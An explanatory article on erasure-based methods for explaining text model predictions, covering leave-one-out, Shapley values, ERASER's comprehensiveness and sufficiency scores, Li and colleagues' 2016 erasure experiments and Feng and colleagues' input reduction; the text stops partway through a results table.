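# Erasing tokens, hidden units and word vectors to explain text model predictions

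## What it means to explain a prediction by erasing part of the input

Erasure, or ablation, is a method for finding out what a machine-learning model relies on. A researcher removes or neutralises part of the model's input or internal state, runs the model again and compares the two outputs. If a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative changes its answer when the word "superb" is removed, the word mattered to that answer. If the output doesn't change, the word may still have mattered, and much of the research on erasure concerns how this can happen.

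The idea is older than its use on text. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) describes two methods from 2008 that score each feature by how much the prediction changes, on average, when that feature's value varies. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) moved a grey square across a photograph and tracked the image classifier's output. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply and the most probable label became "tennis ball", for a ball elsewhere in the picture.

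### The parts of a text classifier

A text model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, called a word vector, and passes these vectors through a series of layers, each computing new numbers from the previous layer's output. Each number computed inside the network is a hidden unit, and the vector of hidden units for one token at one layer is that token's hidden state. In a classifier, the last layer produces a probability for each possible label, and the probabilities add up to 1. The notation f(y|x) means the probability that model f assigns to label y for text x.

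Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied erasure at all of these levels. Some of their networks were small, with word vectors of 50 numbers followed by two intermediate layers of 50 hidden units each. Even at that size, none of the numbers has a predefined meaning.

One way to find meaning in hidden states is to train a second, simple classifier to predict some property of the text, such as its tense, from them. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) gives an example from machine translation. A classifier recovered tense from the network's sentence vectors about 90% of the time, while the translations themselves had the correct tense only 79% of the time. Erasure tests more directly what the model uses,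 because the researcher removes something and observes how the prediction changes.

### Leave-one-out

The simplest kind of erasure removes one token at a time. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, write the score of token i as

leave-one-out score of token i = f(y|x) − f(y|x without token i)

where y is the label that the model gave to the full text. A positive score means that the model's confidence fell when the token was missing, and a negative score means that it rose. For a text of n tokens the method needs n further runs of the model, one per token.

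In an invented example, a classifier with two labels gives the six-token review "superb acting and a wonderful score" a 0.98 probability of being positive. Removing either "superb" or "wonderful" lowers the probability to 0.97, but removing both lowers it to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The other four words make no difference in any combination. Leave-one-out therefore gives 0.01 each to "superb" and "wonderful" and 0 to every other word. These scores make every word look nearly irrelevant, even though "superb" and "wonderful" together account for the whole difference between 0.50 and 0.98.

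The cause is redundancy, since either word is enough to support the prediction without the other. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate this with the logical expression "1 OR 1". The answer is still 1 if either value is hidden, so testing the values one at a time makes both look irrelevant. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, cites the sentence "This movie is mediocre, maybe even bad", where the prediction would stay negative if either criticism were removed.

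A token is necessary if the prediction fails without it, and sufficient if the prediction holds when only that token remains. In the invented review, "superb" and "wonderful" are each sufficient but not necessary. Leave-one-out measures only necessity. Suppose a classifier gives the phrase "not bad" a 0.90 probability of being positive, but gives "bad" alone 0.05 and "not" alone 0.50. Both words are then necessary and neither is sufficient. The leave-one-out scores are 0.85 for "not" and 0.40 for "bad", which add up to 1.25, more than the original probability of 0.90.

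Štrumbelj and Kononenko's remedy was to look at every combination of features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. For the review, the method starts with no words, adds them back one at a time, and records how much each one changes the probability. It then averages each word's changes over all possible orders. The first word of praise added raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.97, and the other adds 0.01. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a score of (0.47 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.24, and the two scores add up to the full 0.48.

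That is a much better account than 0.01 each, but one number per token can't show whether the words' contributions overlap. Two words that each added 0.24 independently would receive the same shares. The exact calculation also doubles in size with every additional feature, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko went on to estimate it by sampling.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Another way around redundancy is to score a set of tokens together, once for need and once for being enough. The usual pair of scores comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each correct answer. They took the idea from earlier work by Yu and colleagues. For a selected set of tokens r,

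comprehensiveness = f(y|x) − f(y|x without r)

sufficiency = f(y|x) − f(y|r alone)

Higher comprehensiveness is better, since removing the right tokens should weaken the prediction. Lower sufficiency is better, since keeping only the right tokens should leave the prediction unchanged. The name "sufficiency" is misleading, because a set of tokens that is perfectly sufficient in the everyday sense has a score of zero. The score is negative when the model is more confident with the selected tokens alone than with the full text.

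For the invented review the scores come out like this:

| Selected tokens | P(positive) without them | P(positive) with them alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| superb, wonderful | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| acting, and, a, score | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| all six tokens | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

"Superb" on its own has an almost perfect sufficiency score but a very low comprehensiveness score, a gap that suggests redundancy. The pair scores well on both measures, but so does the whole review, which explains nothing. The scores are therefore meaningful only at a fixed length. When a method ranks tokens instead of selecting them, DeYoung and colleagues either take as many top tokens as people marked on average in that dataset, or average the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Their film reviews average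 774 tokens, so the top 1% is about eight tokens.

### Why human highlights cannot settle the matter

Checking whether an explanation picks out the same words that people marked in ERASER measures how plausible the explanation is, not how faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction. Human judgement can only assess plausibility, because people who already knew what the model was doing wouldn't need the explanation. Human labels can't measure faithfulness either, because a method should explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and the words that support the correct answer may have had no part in a wrong one.

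Lyu and colleagues describe two extremes. A complete copy of the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but useless to a reader. A list of the words that readers themselves would have relied on would be perfectly plausible, but it would have nothing to do with the model. A sentiment classifier whose explanation highlights "the" and "a" is an awkward case between the two. The explanation may be wrong, or the classifier may really depend on those words because of some accident in its training data, and a reader can't tell which from the highlighted text alone.

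An explanation can help its users without accurately describing how the model made its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions.

DeYoung and colleagues found that the token ranking that agrees best with human highlights doesn't always score best on comprehensiveness. They compared several ways of ranking tokens, including attention (the weights with which a network mixes its token vectors) and LIME, which erases many random subsets of tokens and fits a simple linear model to the predictions. On film reviews, attention agreed best with the human highlights, scoring 0.417 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.280 for LIME. But LIME did better on comprehensiveness,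 with 0.187 against 0.129 for attention. The film reviews are better evidence than BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, where the contrast looks larger but the classifier was poor. On BoolQ, attention scored 0.525 for agreement, against about 0.07 for the other rankings, and only 0.010 for comprehensiveness, but no ranking scored above 0.028 on comprehensiveness. The two measures favored the same ranking on e-SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and LIME came out ahead on both.

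LIME has some advantage on these scores because it finds important tokens by erasing words, and the scores are also computed by erasing words. According to Lyu and colleagues, the most basic assumption of such tests is in effect that one erasure-based explanation is the truth against which all others should be measured. Jacovi and Goldberg identify a further assumption, which they do not endorse, that the parts of an input contribute independently. The review with two words of praise is a small counterexample to this second assumption.

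The scores can also be manipulated. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), a random ranking of tokens, which explains nothing, had a comprehensiveness of 0.05 on Evidence Inference, a dataset of clinical-trial reports. Adding an algorithm that handles erased inputs differently from whole ones raised this to 0.65, while the classifier's task score stayed at 58.2. High comprehensiveness together with low sufficiency is therefore some evidence of faithfulness if nobody has tuned the model to achieve it, but very weak evidence otherwise.

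Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will ever be strictly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must fail on some inputs. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on what kinds of text. No agreed formal definition of faithfulness has followed, and four years later Lyu and colleagues found that researchers still mostly defined it by whichever test they were using.

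### Three choices behind every erasure method

Anyone who explains a prediction by erasure has to decide what to erase, what to put in its place, and which combinations to try.

Researchers can erase a token, a phrase or a whole sentence, or they can erase a single dimension of a word vector, a hidden unit or an entire hidden state inside the network. Erasing a word gives an explanation that people can read, while erasing a hidden unit shows something about how the network distributes its work and is usually harder to interpret.

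The choice of what replaces an erased token is easy to overlook, because "the text without token i" sounds like one specific input. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) includes this choice explicitly in its formula. It represents an explanation as a string of ones and zeros, one per token, and a separate Replace function determines what the model receives wherever there is a zero. That could be nothing, a special mask token or a vector of zeros, among other options, and the scores can depend on which is used.

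The problem is hard because there are so many combinations of tokens to test. Each token can be kept or erased, so a text of n tokens has 2^n possible subsets. The six-token review has 64, few enough to test them all, but a text of 20 tokens has just over a million. The documents in MultiRC, one of the shorter reading tasks in ERASER, average 303 tokens, which gives about 10^91 subsets. Leave-one-out tests 303 of these. Erasing every pair as well would have exposed the redundancy between "superb" and "wonderful" in the review, but it would take 45,753 more runs for a 303-token document. It would also miss redundancy among three words, and testing every triple would take about 4.6 million more runs.

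*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 existing methods by three slightly different choices: how a method removes features, what model behaviour it examines, and how it summarises each feature's influence. The first corresponds to the choice of replacement. The third covers much of the choice of subsets, since removing features one by one requires far fewer subsets than computing the Shapley value. The second is an additional choice. Feng and colleagues track the label the model predicted, whereas Li and colleagues track the correct label. When the model is wrong, erasing the same word can raise one label's score and lower the other's.

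Some methods look for the smallest set of tokens whose removal changes the prediction, and others look for the smallest set that preserves it. Lyu and colleagues note that finding either set exactly is intractable, so researchers use an approximate search or train a second model to propose the set in one pass.

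## Erasing vector dimensions, hidden units and words (2016)

Li and colleagues erased word-vector dimensions, hidden units, single words and finally groups of words in networks that labelled words or classified the sentiment of reviews. They used the same formula to score each erasure of a single dimension, unit or word, and the choice of formula strongly affects the results.

### A score based on relative loss

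The formula uses the network's loss, S = −log P, where P is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The loss is 0 when P is 1 and grows without limit as P approaches 0. For one example, the importance of an item is

importance = (S after erasure − S) / S

and the final score is the average over many examples. The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which would give every harmful erasure a negative score. Its tables match the version above, because their scores go up to 104 and never fall below −1. A loss can't be less than 0, so −1 is the lowest score that this version allows, while there is no upper limit.

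Suppose erasing a word lowers P from 0.90 to 0.30. The loss rises from 0.105 to 1.204, which gives an importance of about 10.4. If P had fallen from 0.99 to 0.30, the loss would have risen from 0.010 to 1.204, and the importance would be about 119.

| P before | P after | Fall in P | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.7 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 10.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 10.6 |
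| 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 119 |

Dividing by S makes the score depend heavily on the network's initial confidence. A fall in the correct label's probability from 0.99 to 0.89 scores slightly more than a fall from 0.90 to 0.30, even though only the second makes a network with two labels give the wrong answer. Averaging doesn't remove the problem, because a single example that falls from 0.999 to 0.30 scores about 1,200, more than the total for a hundred examples that fall from 0.90 to 0.30 and score 10.4 each.

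When a classifier is nearly certain, the score can be large even if the change in confidence is too small to notice. In *Double Trouble* (2021), a classifier rated the sentence "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age" as positive with a confidence of 1.0, and the confidence stayed at 1.0 whichever word was removed. Rounding would hide a drop from 0.99999 to 0.9999, but the removed word would have an importance of 9.

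Plain differences avoid this. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) credits the erasure of words to Li and colleagues but subtracts one probability, or one raw class score, from the other without dividing. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) also uses the plain fall in probability, and recommends leave-one-out for checking models before deployment because it needs only the model's predictions.

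### The dominant dimension in GloVe vectors

Li and colleagues first studied networks that classify individual words. The eight tasks included part of speech, types of names, prefixes, sentiment and word frequency. The input for each word was a vector of 50 numbers, computed beforehand with either word2vec or GloVe, two methods that derive a word's vector from the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. After training a network, Li and colleagues set one dimension to zero in every word vector, ran the network again and calculated that dimension's importance.

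With GloVe vectors, dimension 31 was far more important than any other on almost every task. Li and colleagues removed it and trained new networks, and dimension 26 became dominant instead. Only after they had removed both did importance spread across most of the remaining dimensions. The new networks were nevertheless about as accurate as the original ones:

| GloVe vectors used in training | Part of speech (accuracy) | Names (accuracy) | Sentiment (accuracy) | Frequency (loss, lower is better) |
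|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 50 dimensions | 0.912 | 0.954 | 0.857 | 0.349 |
| without 31 | 0.915 | 0.954 | 0.818 | 0.355 |
| without 31 and 26 | 0.914 | 0.959 | 0.860 | 0.413 |
| all 50, with dropout | 0.857 | 0.953 | 0.820 | 0.861 |

The dip in sentiment accuracy when only dimension 31 was removed is probably noise. The difference amounts to about 17 of the 446 test words, and it disappeared when dimension 26 was also removed. The only lasting harm was to word-frequency prediction, where the loss rose by 18%.

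The original networks relied on dimension 31, since zeroing it after training hurt their performance a lot. But the tasks didn't require it, because a network trained without it could get nearly all the same information from other dimensions. An erasure score measures only how much one trained network relies on what was erased. Whether a task requires it depends on what the rest of the input contains. Retraining can test that, but it produces a different network, so it can't show what the original one was using.

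Li and colleagues then worked out what the two dimensions represent. Across words, the size of dimension 31 was correlated with word frequency (R² = 0.55, meaning that one accounts for 55% of the variance in the other), and the size of dimension 26 was correlated with it more weakly (R² = 0.27). They also trained networks with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen numbers during training so that a network can't depend on a few of them. With dropout, the influence of both dimensions fell sharply in most tasks but remained prominent in frequency prediction. Dropout lowered accuracy on parts of speech by over five percentage points, whereas removing the two dimensions had not lowered it.

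Word2vec vectors had no dimension strongly tied to frequency, and networks trained on them predicted frequency much less well, with a loss of 1.059. Li and colleagues suggest this is because word2vec skips many occurrences of common words during training. Their explanation fits the results of *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022), which trained both kinds of vectors on Wikipedia and measured how similar random pairs of words were. GloVe vectors were moderately to highly similar for words in the same frequency range, but not for words in very different ranges. Word2vec vectors did not show this pattern.

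Setting dimension 31 to zero may also exaggerate its importance. UMass' *Word embedding demo* (2021), a university class exercise, prints a few vectors from the public file of 50-number GloVe vectors. For the common word "themselves", the 31st number is 3.05, more than twice the size of any other number in the vector. For the rarer word "ketchup", it is −0.23. Zeroing this dimension therefore barely changes "ketchup" but gives "themselves" a value more typical of a rare word. The network may then receive false information about word frequency, as well as losing the correct information, and this could partly explain a large rise in loss.

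Much larger networks also have a few dimensions tied to word frequency. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) found that the size of some extreme values inside language models was correlated with token frequency, but could not establish that frequency caused them. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) searched the last layer of eight language models for dimensions with extreme values on at least half of all inputs. In most of the models, these dimensions favored very common tokens such as "the". Zeroing the 38 they found in Qwen-14B, out of several thousand, cut its accuracy at predicting the next token from 49.9% to 32.2%. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed any model's accuracy by more than 0.1%. But OPT-13B and Gemma-9B lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy when their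 extreme dimensions were zeroed, so extreme values alone don't show that a model relies on a dimension. The models were not retrained after zeroing, which makes these results less informative than the GloVe result about whether the dimensions are necessary.

### Hidden units in higher layers

Li and colleagues also zeroed the 50 hidden units in each layer of their word-classifying networks, one at a time. Importance was generally lower and more evenly spread in the higher layers. They concluded that the networks take information from a few important input dimensions and distribute it over many units, which makes the final decision less sensitive to a change in any one of them.

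Redundancy would produce low scores for single units, as with the two words of praise in the invented review. The scores could be low whether all fifty units contribute to the prediction or only a smaller group does, with some duplication. The size of the change may also matter. The hidden units used the tanh function, which keeps every value between −1 and 1, so zeroing one always changes it by less than 1, while zeroing dimension 31 of "themselves" changes it by 3. Researchers later developed other ways of ablating hidden units, including replacing a unit with its average value.

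### Words in film reviews

Li and colleagues next erased words from sentences in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 11,855 sentences from film reviews, each labeled on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They compared three networks. A standard recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sentence one word at a time and updates its hidden state after each word. An LSTM adds gates that control what the network stores and discards, and a Bi-LSTM processes the sentence in both directions. On whole sentences, accuracy was 0.453 for the RNN, 0.501 for the LSTM and 0.526 for the Bi-LSTM.

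In all three networks the highest-ranked words were strong expressions of opinion. "Masterpiece" came first in both LSTMs, and "pathetic" came first in the RNN. The scores themselves were very different:

| Erased word | RNN | LSTM | Bi-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| masterpiece | 3.3 | 32 | 104 |
| greatest | 0.74 | 5.59 | 9.46 |
| worst | 0.97 | 4.70 | 7.74 |
| hated | 4.34 | 3.51 | 6.56 |
| disaster | 0.02 | 3.36 | 3.73 |

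Li and colleagues took the larger scores as evidence that LSTMs focus better on sentiment words, presumably because of their gates. They may be right, but the scores are weak evidence. If erasing a word lowered P from 0.60 to 0.30 in the RNN and from 0.97 to 0.67 in the Bi-LSTM, both would lose 30 percentage points, but the word's importance would be 1.4 in the RNN and 12 in the Bi-LSTM. More accurate networks often give higher probabilities to correct labels, and that alone would raise their scores. Li and colleagues report how accurate each network was but not how confident, so we can't separate the two explanations. Each word's score is also an average over the test sentences that contain it, and a rare word may appear in very few. A score of 104 for "masterpiece" could come mostly from one sentence that the Bi-LSTM was almost certain about.

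The RNN's score of 0.02 for "disaster" is more informative. It means that erasing the word raised the network's loss by only 2% on average, a small change at any level of confidence, although increases in some sentences could have cancelled decreases in others. The word lists are also more reliable than the comparison between networks, because differences in confidence alone seem unlikely to put so many words expressing strong opinions at the top.

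### Negative scores and error analysis

A word has a negative score when removing it lowers the network's loss. Li and colleagues proposed using these scores to find out why a network makes mistakes. The Bi-LSTM's most negative score was −0.90, for "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". The review is negative, and the network apparently gave too much weight to praise in a subordinate part of the sentence. "Skip" scored −0.83 in the positive review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity". The word usually means that a film isn't worth seeing, but here it applies to work. Other common causes of error were irony, emotional words that describe the plot, and phrases such as "should be enjoying".

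A score of −0.90 means that erasing the word removed nine tenths of the loss. P may have risen from 0.10 to 0.79, which corrects a mistake, or from 0.90 to 0.99, where the label was already right. Words with negative scores therefore need a second check to see whether the network's original label was wrong. Some words on the list don't look like causes of error. "Captivating", for example, scores −0.76 in the positive review "a captivating cross-cultural comedy of manners". The word probably pushes the network from "positive" towards "very positive", which lowers the probability of the correct label even though the network rightly treats the word as positive.

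Li and colleagues present the negative words as examples and don't measure how many errors removing them would fix. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) comes closer to measuring this. It ranks words by layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which passes a class score back through the network and divides it among the input words. When the researchers zeroed the vectors of the words that counted most strongly against the correct class, accuracy rose. A follow-up, *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016), also deleted words from documents that the classifier had got wrong, and removing the words LRP identified again raised accuracy. This ranking requires knowing the correct class, so this kind of deletion can help diagnose a classifier but can't improve its predictions on new text.

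### Omission scores

Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, developed a similar method in parallel. They deleted a word and measured how far the network's final hidden state moved:

omission score of word i = 1 − cosine(h(sentence), h(sentence without word i))

Here h is the hidden state at the end of the sentence, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The score doesn't need a correct label, so it works for networks that aren't classifiers. But it doesn't show whether the word helped or harmed the output, or whether the change in h affected the output at all.

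The main network had two parts that shared word vectors and learned from image captions. One part predicted the image that a caption described, and the other predicted the next word. For the caption "a baby sits on a bed laughing with a laptop computer open", the image part had high scores for "baby" and "bed". An image search using its prediction for the full caption found a picture of a baby on a bed with a laptop. When "baby" was removed from the caption, the search found a man lying on a bed, so the removal that moved the hidden state also visibly changed the output.

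Kádár and colleagues also analysed about 260,000 words of captions. In the image part, nouns had the highest omission scores, followed by adjectives, while verbs had surprisingly low scores. In the next-word part, the scores were more even across kinds of words. They then tested how well facts about a word predicted its score. A word's identity explained 49% of the variance in the image part and 36% in the next-word part. Adding the word's position raised the figure for the next-word part to 70%, since the words just before the end of a sentence affect the final state the most. For the image part, grammatical role added slightly more than position. The same noun had a high score as the subject of a sentence and a low one when it followed "and", as "baby" does in "A cow and its baby eating grass". This is evidence that the network's use of a word depends on more than which word it is.

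Neither group checked its word scores against words known in advance to be relevant. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) made this check with two tests in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*. They compared deleting a word, as Kádár and colleagues had done, with replacing its vector by zeros, a method they attribute to Li and colleagues. In both cases, they scored the word by the plain change in the class score. In one test, a network predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural, so the subject should have scored highest. Across four recurrent networks, it did so in 85% to 91% of correct predictions with zeroing and 79% to 81% with deletion, compared with 27% for a randomly chosen word. Poerner and colleagues think deletion disrupts the grammar of the sentence more than zeroing does.

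In the other test, they shuffled sentences from different documents and joined them in groups of ten. A method succeeded if its highest-scoring word came from a document with the label that the network predicted. On newsgroup posts, with an LSTM, zeroing succeeded 60% of the time and deletion 54%, compared with 79% for LRP. On Yelp reviews, with a network that detects short phrases, both forms of erasure succeeded 61% of the time, worse than the 66% for a random word. Poerner and colleagues cite an earlier finding that erasure can lack sensitivity when there are more relevant words than it removes at once. A Yelp review with several complimentary sentences is a natural example. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) is more favorable to erasure and recommends zeroing as one way to find influential words in a sentiment LSTM. However, its evidence comes from an experiment that perturbs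 the input, and such experiments tend to favor methods that also perturb it.

### An eraser trained to change the label

Redundancy is less of a problem if the method can erase several words together. In their last experiment, Li and colleagues looked for the smallest set of words D whose removal changes the model's label for a text. *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review* (2019) describes an earlier method by Martens and Provost that explains a document's class by a minimal set of words with this property. *CIDR* (2023) addresses a version called the minimal feature removal problem, in which the removal must sufficiently lower the predicted probability. An exact search would have to test every combination of words, so Li and colleagues trained a second model to choose D by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns from the resulting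 rewards.

The second model, called the policy, outputs a probability of erasing each word in a text, using the sentiment model's hidden state at that word as input. Words are then erased at random according to these probabilities, and the sentiment model labels the remaining text. The reward is 1/|D| if the label changes, where |D| is the number of erased words, and 0 otherwise. Changing the label by erasing two words therefore gives a reward of 0.5, while erasing ten gives 0.1. The sentiment model stays fixed throughout.

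A penalty discourages scattered deletions. It equals a constant γ times the number of switches between keeping and erasing within each sentence. Erasing three adjacent words in the middle of a sentence adds 2γ to the penalty, because there is one switch at each end, while erasing three separate words there adds 6γ. The total reward R is 1/|D| or 0, minus this penalty.

Erasing a word is a yes-or-no choice, so the usual method of training a network, which follows smooth changes in its output, can't pass through it directly. Li and colleagues estimated the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the policy's weights, from sampled erasures:

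gradient ≈ (R − b) × gradient of log π(z)

Here z is the string of choices for one text, π(z) is the probability the policy gave that string, and b is the reward another small network predicted. If the predicted reward was 0.20, training makes those choices more likely when the actual reward is 0.45 and less likely when it is 0.05. Subtracting b makes the estimates vary less without biasing them.

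The reward doesn't quite match the stated aim. Without the penalty, a policy that always erases three words and always changes the label gets an average reward of 0.33. One that erases a single word and changes the label only 40% of the time gets 0.40, so training would favor it even though it fails on most texts. The sets the policy finds are therefore not guaranteed to be minimal or to change the label.

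Li and colleagues used about 870,000 hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, averaging 120 words, with separate ratings from 1 to 5 for four aspects of each hotel: rooms, service, value and location. Ratings for different aspects usually agree, so for each aspect they selected the 50,000 reviews in which its rating differed most from the average of the others. They trained policies for two sentiment models, a Bi-LSTM and a memory network, which uses attention to select relevant words and sentences.

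Li and colleagues show the erased words in four reviews for each model. With the memory network, the policy mostly erased short phrases about the right aspect. With the Bi-LSTM, it erased more words and sometimes removed passages about other aspects or about the hotel as a whole. Li and colleagues concluded that the memory network was the better sentiment model. They give no figures for how often the policies changed the label, how many words the policies erased on average, or how the policies compared with erasing words in order of their leave-one-out scores. Belinkov and Glass found in their survey that visualisations of neural networks were often evaluated only through examples at the time.

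The sentiment models were also poor. The Bi-LSTM predicted room ratings correctly 29.8% of the time and the memory network 39.4%, while a much simpler classifier that used single words reached 42.0% and beat the Bi-LSTM on all four aspects. If a policy erased a remark about breakfast to change a room rating, the Bi-LSTM might have been relying on that remark, or the policy might have failed to find a better set of words. Changing one of five ratings is also a modest result, since a move from 3 to 4 counts as much as a move from 1 to 5. Later trained erasers mostly aimed instead to keep the label while using as few words as possible.

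## Removing words until almost none are left (2018)

Li and colleagues trained their eraser to find words whose removal changes a label. Feng and colleagues instead deleted the words that seemed to matter least, continuing as long as the model gave the same answer. This should leave only the words that the prediction depends on. Usually just one or two words remained, and people could make little sense of them.

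### How input reduction works

Feng and colleagues call their procedure input reduction:

1. Run the model on the full text and record its prediction.
2. Give every remaining word a leave-one-out score.
3. Delete the word with the lowest score and run the model again.
4. If the prediction is the same, go back to step 2. If it has changed, put the last word back and stop.

The procedure preserves the model's own prediction, right or wrong.

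Exact scoring is slow, since reducing a ten-word question to one word takes 10 + 9 + … + 2 = 54 runs. Feng and colleagues instead estimated the scores from the gradient, which measures how quickly the model's confidence changes as each number in a word's vector changes:

score of word i ≈ (vector of word i) · (gradient of f(y|x) with respect to that vector)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. The sum estimates how far the confidence would fall if the whole vector shrank to zero, and one forward and one backward pass through the network are enough to compute it for every word. Zeroing a vector isn't quite the same as deleting a word, but Feng and colleagues report that using the estimates led to the same words being removed as an exhaustive search.

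Always deleting the lowest-scoring word can reach a point where that deletion changes the prediction but deleting another word wouldn't. Feng and colleagues therefore added beam search, which tries several deletions at each step and keeps more than one shortened version. They considered the five lowest-scoring words at first, fewer as the text shrank, and only the lowest-scoring one once four words were left.

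They tested three tasks in which the model receives two inputs, and removed words from only one of them. In SQuAD, the model answers a question by marking a span of words in a paragraph. In SNLI, it decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). In VQA, it answers a question about a picture. They shortened the question in SQuAD and VQA, and the hypothesis in SNLI. The shortened inputs averaged 2.3 words in SQuAD, 1.5 in SNLI and 2.3 in VQA. The SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

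### The Broncos question

One SQuAD paragraph describes where two American football teams prepared for the Super Bowl. The Panthers practiced at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University. The model predicts where the answer starts and where it ends, with a separate confidence for each, and it predicted "Stanford University" at every step below.

| Question | Next word deleted | Confidence (start, end) |
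|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | Broncos | 0.90, 0.89 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | the | 0.92, 0.88 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | for | 0.91, 0.88 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | Bowl | 0.92, 0.89 |
| Where did practice the Super? | the | 0.94, 0.90 |
| Where did practice Super? | Where | 0.93, 0.90 |
| did practice Super? | | 0.40, 0.50 |

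The first deletion, "Broncos", makes the question unanswerable, because only the team's name distinguishes Stanford from San Jose State. Yet "Broncos" had the lowest score in the sentence, and the start confidence rose slightly without it. Confidence fell substantially only when "Where" was deleted. The model may have been matching "practice" to the phrase "practiced at" in the paragraph, which would lead it to Stanford whichever team the question named.

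### What people made of the remainders

Feng and colleagues sampled 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. They showed the original texts to one group of crowd workers and the reduced texts to another. Workers also saw each original beside two shortened versions, one from input reduction and one cut at random to the same length. They then chose between the shortened versions.

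| Task | Human accuracy, original (%) | Human accuracy, reduced (%) | Chose reduced over random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 | 42.3 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.6 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 49.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 61.6 |

The SQuAD accuracies are F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. The model had answered all of these examples correctly, and the reduction preserves its answers, so its own accuracy stayed at 100%.

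Feng and colleagues conclude that the reduced texts don't contain enough information to support any label. This seems right for SQuAD, but the SNLI figures are less clear. Someone who ignored the hypotheses would have accuracies on the three labels that add up to about 100%, however strongly they favored one label. The workers' accuracies on reduced hypotheses add up to 141%, so the fragments still contained some information about the label. In VQA, workers also preferred the reduced question to the random one more often than chance, and someone who saw only "flower?" beside a picture of a yellow flower might still guess the answer.

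### Overconfidence and shifting rankings

Feng and colleagues give two explanations for the strange remainders, the first of which is overconfidence. Ordinary training rewards a model for giving high probability to the correct label of real sentences, but doesn't train it to give low confidence on a fragment such as "did". They compare the fragments to "rubbish examples" from image research, which are inputs such as pure noise that a classifier labels with high confidence. To check whether overfitting late in training was the cause, they also reduced SQuAD questions with copies of the model saved after each earlier round of training, and got similar results.

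The other explanation is that the ranking of words can change completely after a single deletion. One SQuAD question began as "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" At the second step, "advertisement" was the most important word. After the lowest-ranked word was removed, "advertisement" became the least important and was deleted next. If the model simply added up a contribution from each word, deleting one would not change the other scores. These networks combine words in more complicated ways, so a leave-one-out ranking for the full sentence may not hold for any shorter version.

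This helps explain why leave-one-out often highlights sensible words while input reduction ends with nonsense. Leave-one-out ranks the words once, but input reduction ranks them again after every deletion, in sentences that look less and less like English.

### Training the model to be unsure

If overconfidence is the problem, a model could learn to be less confident about reduced texts. Feng and colleagues used entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all labels are equally likely. With three labels, equal probabilities give an entropy of 1.10, while probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.11. They reduced every training example and then trained the existing model further to maximise

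sum of log f(y|x) over the original examples + λ × sum of the entropy over the reduced examples

The first part preserves accuracy on normal text, the second encourages uncertainty on fragments, and the constant λ sets the balance between them.

| Task | Model accuracy before (%) | Model accuracy after (%) | Words left before | Words left after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.4 | 78.0 | 2.27 | 4.97 |
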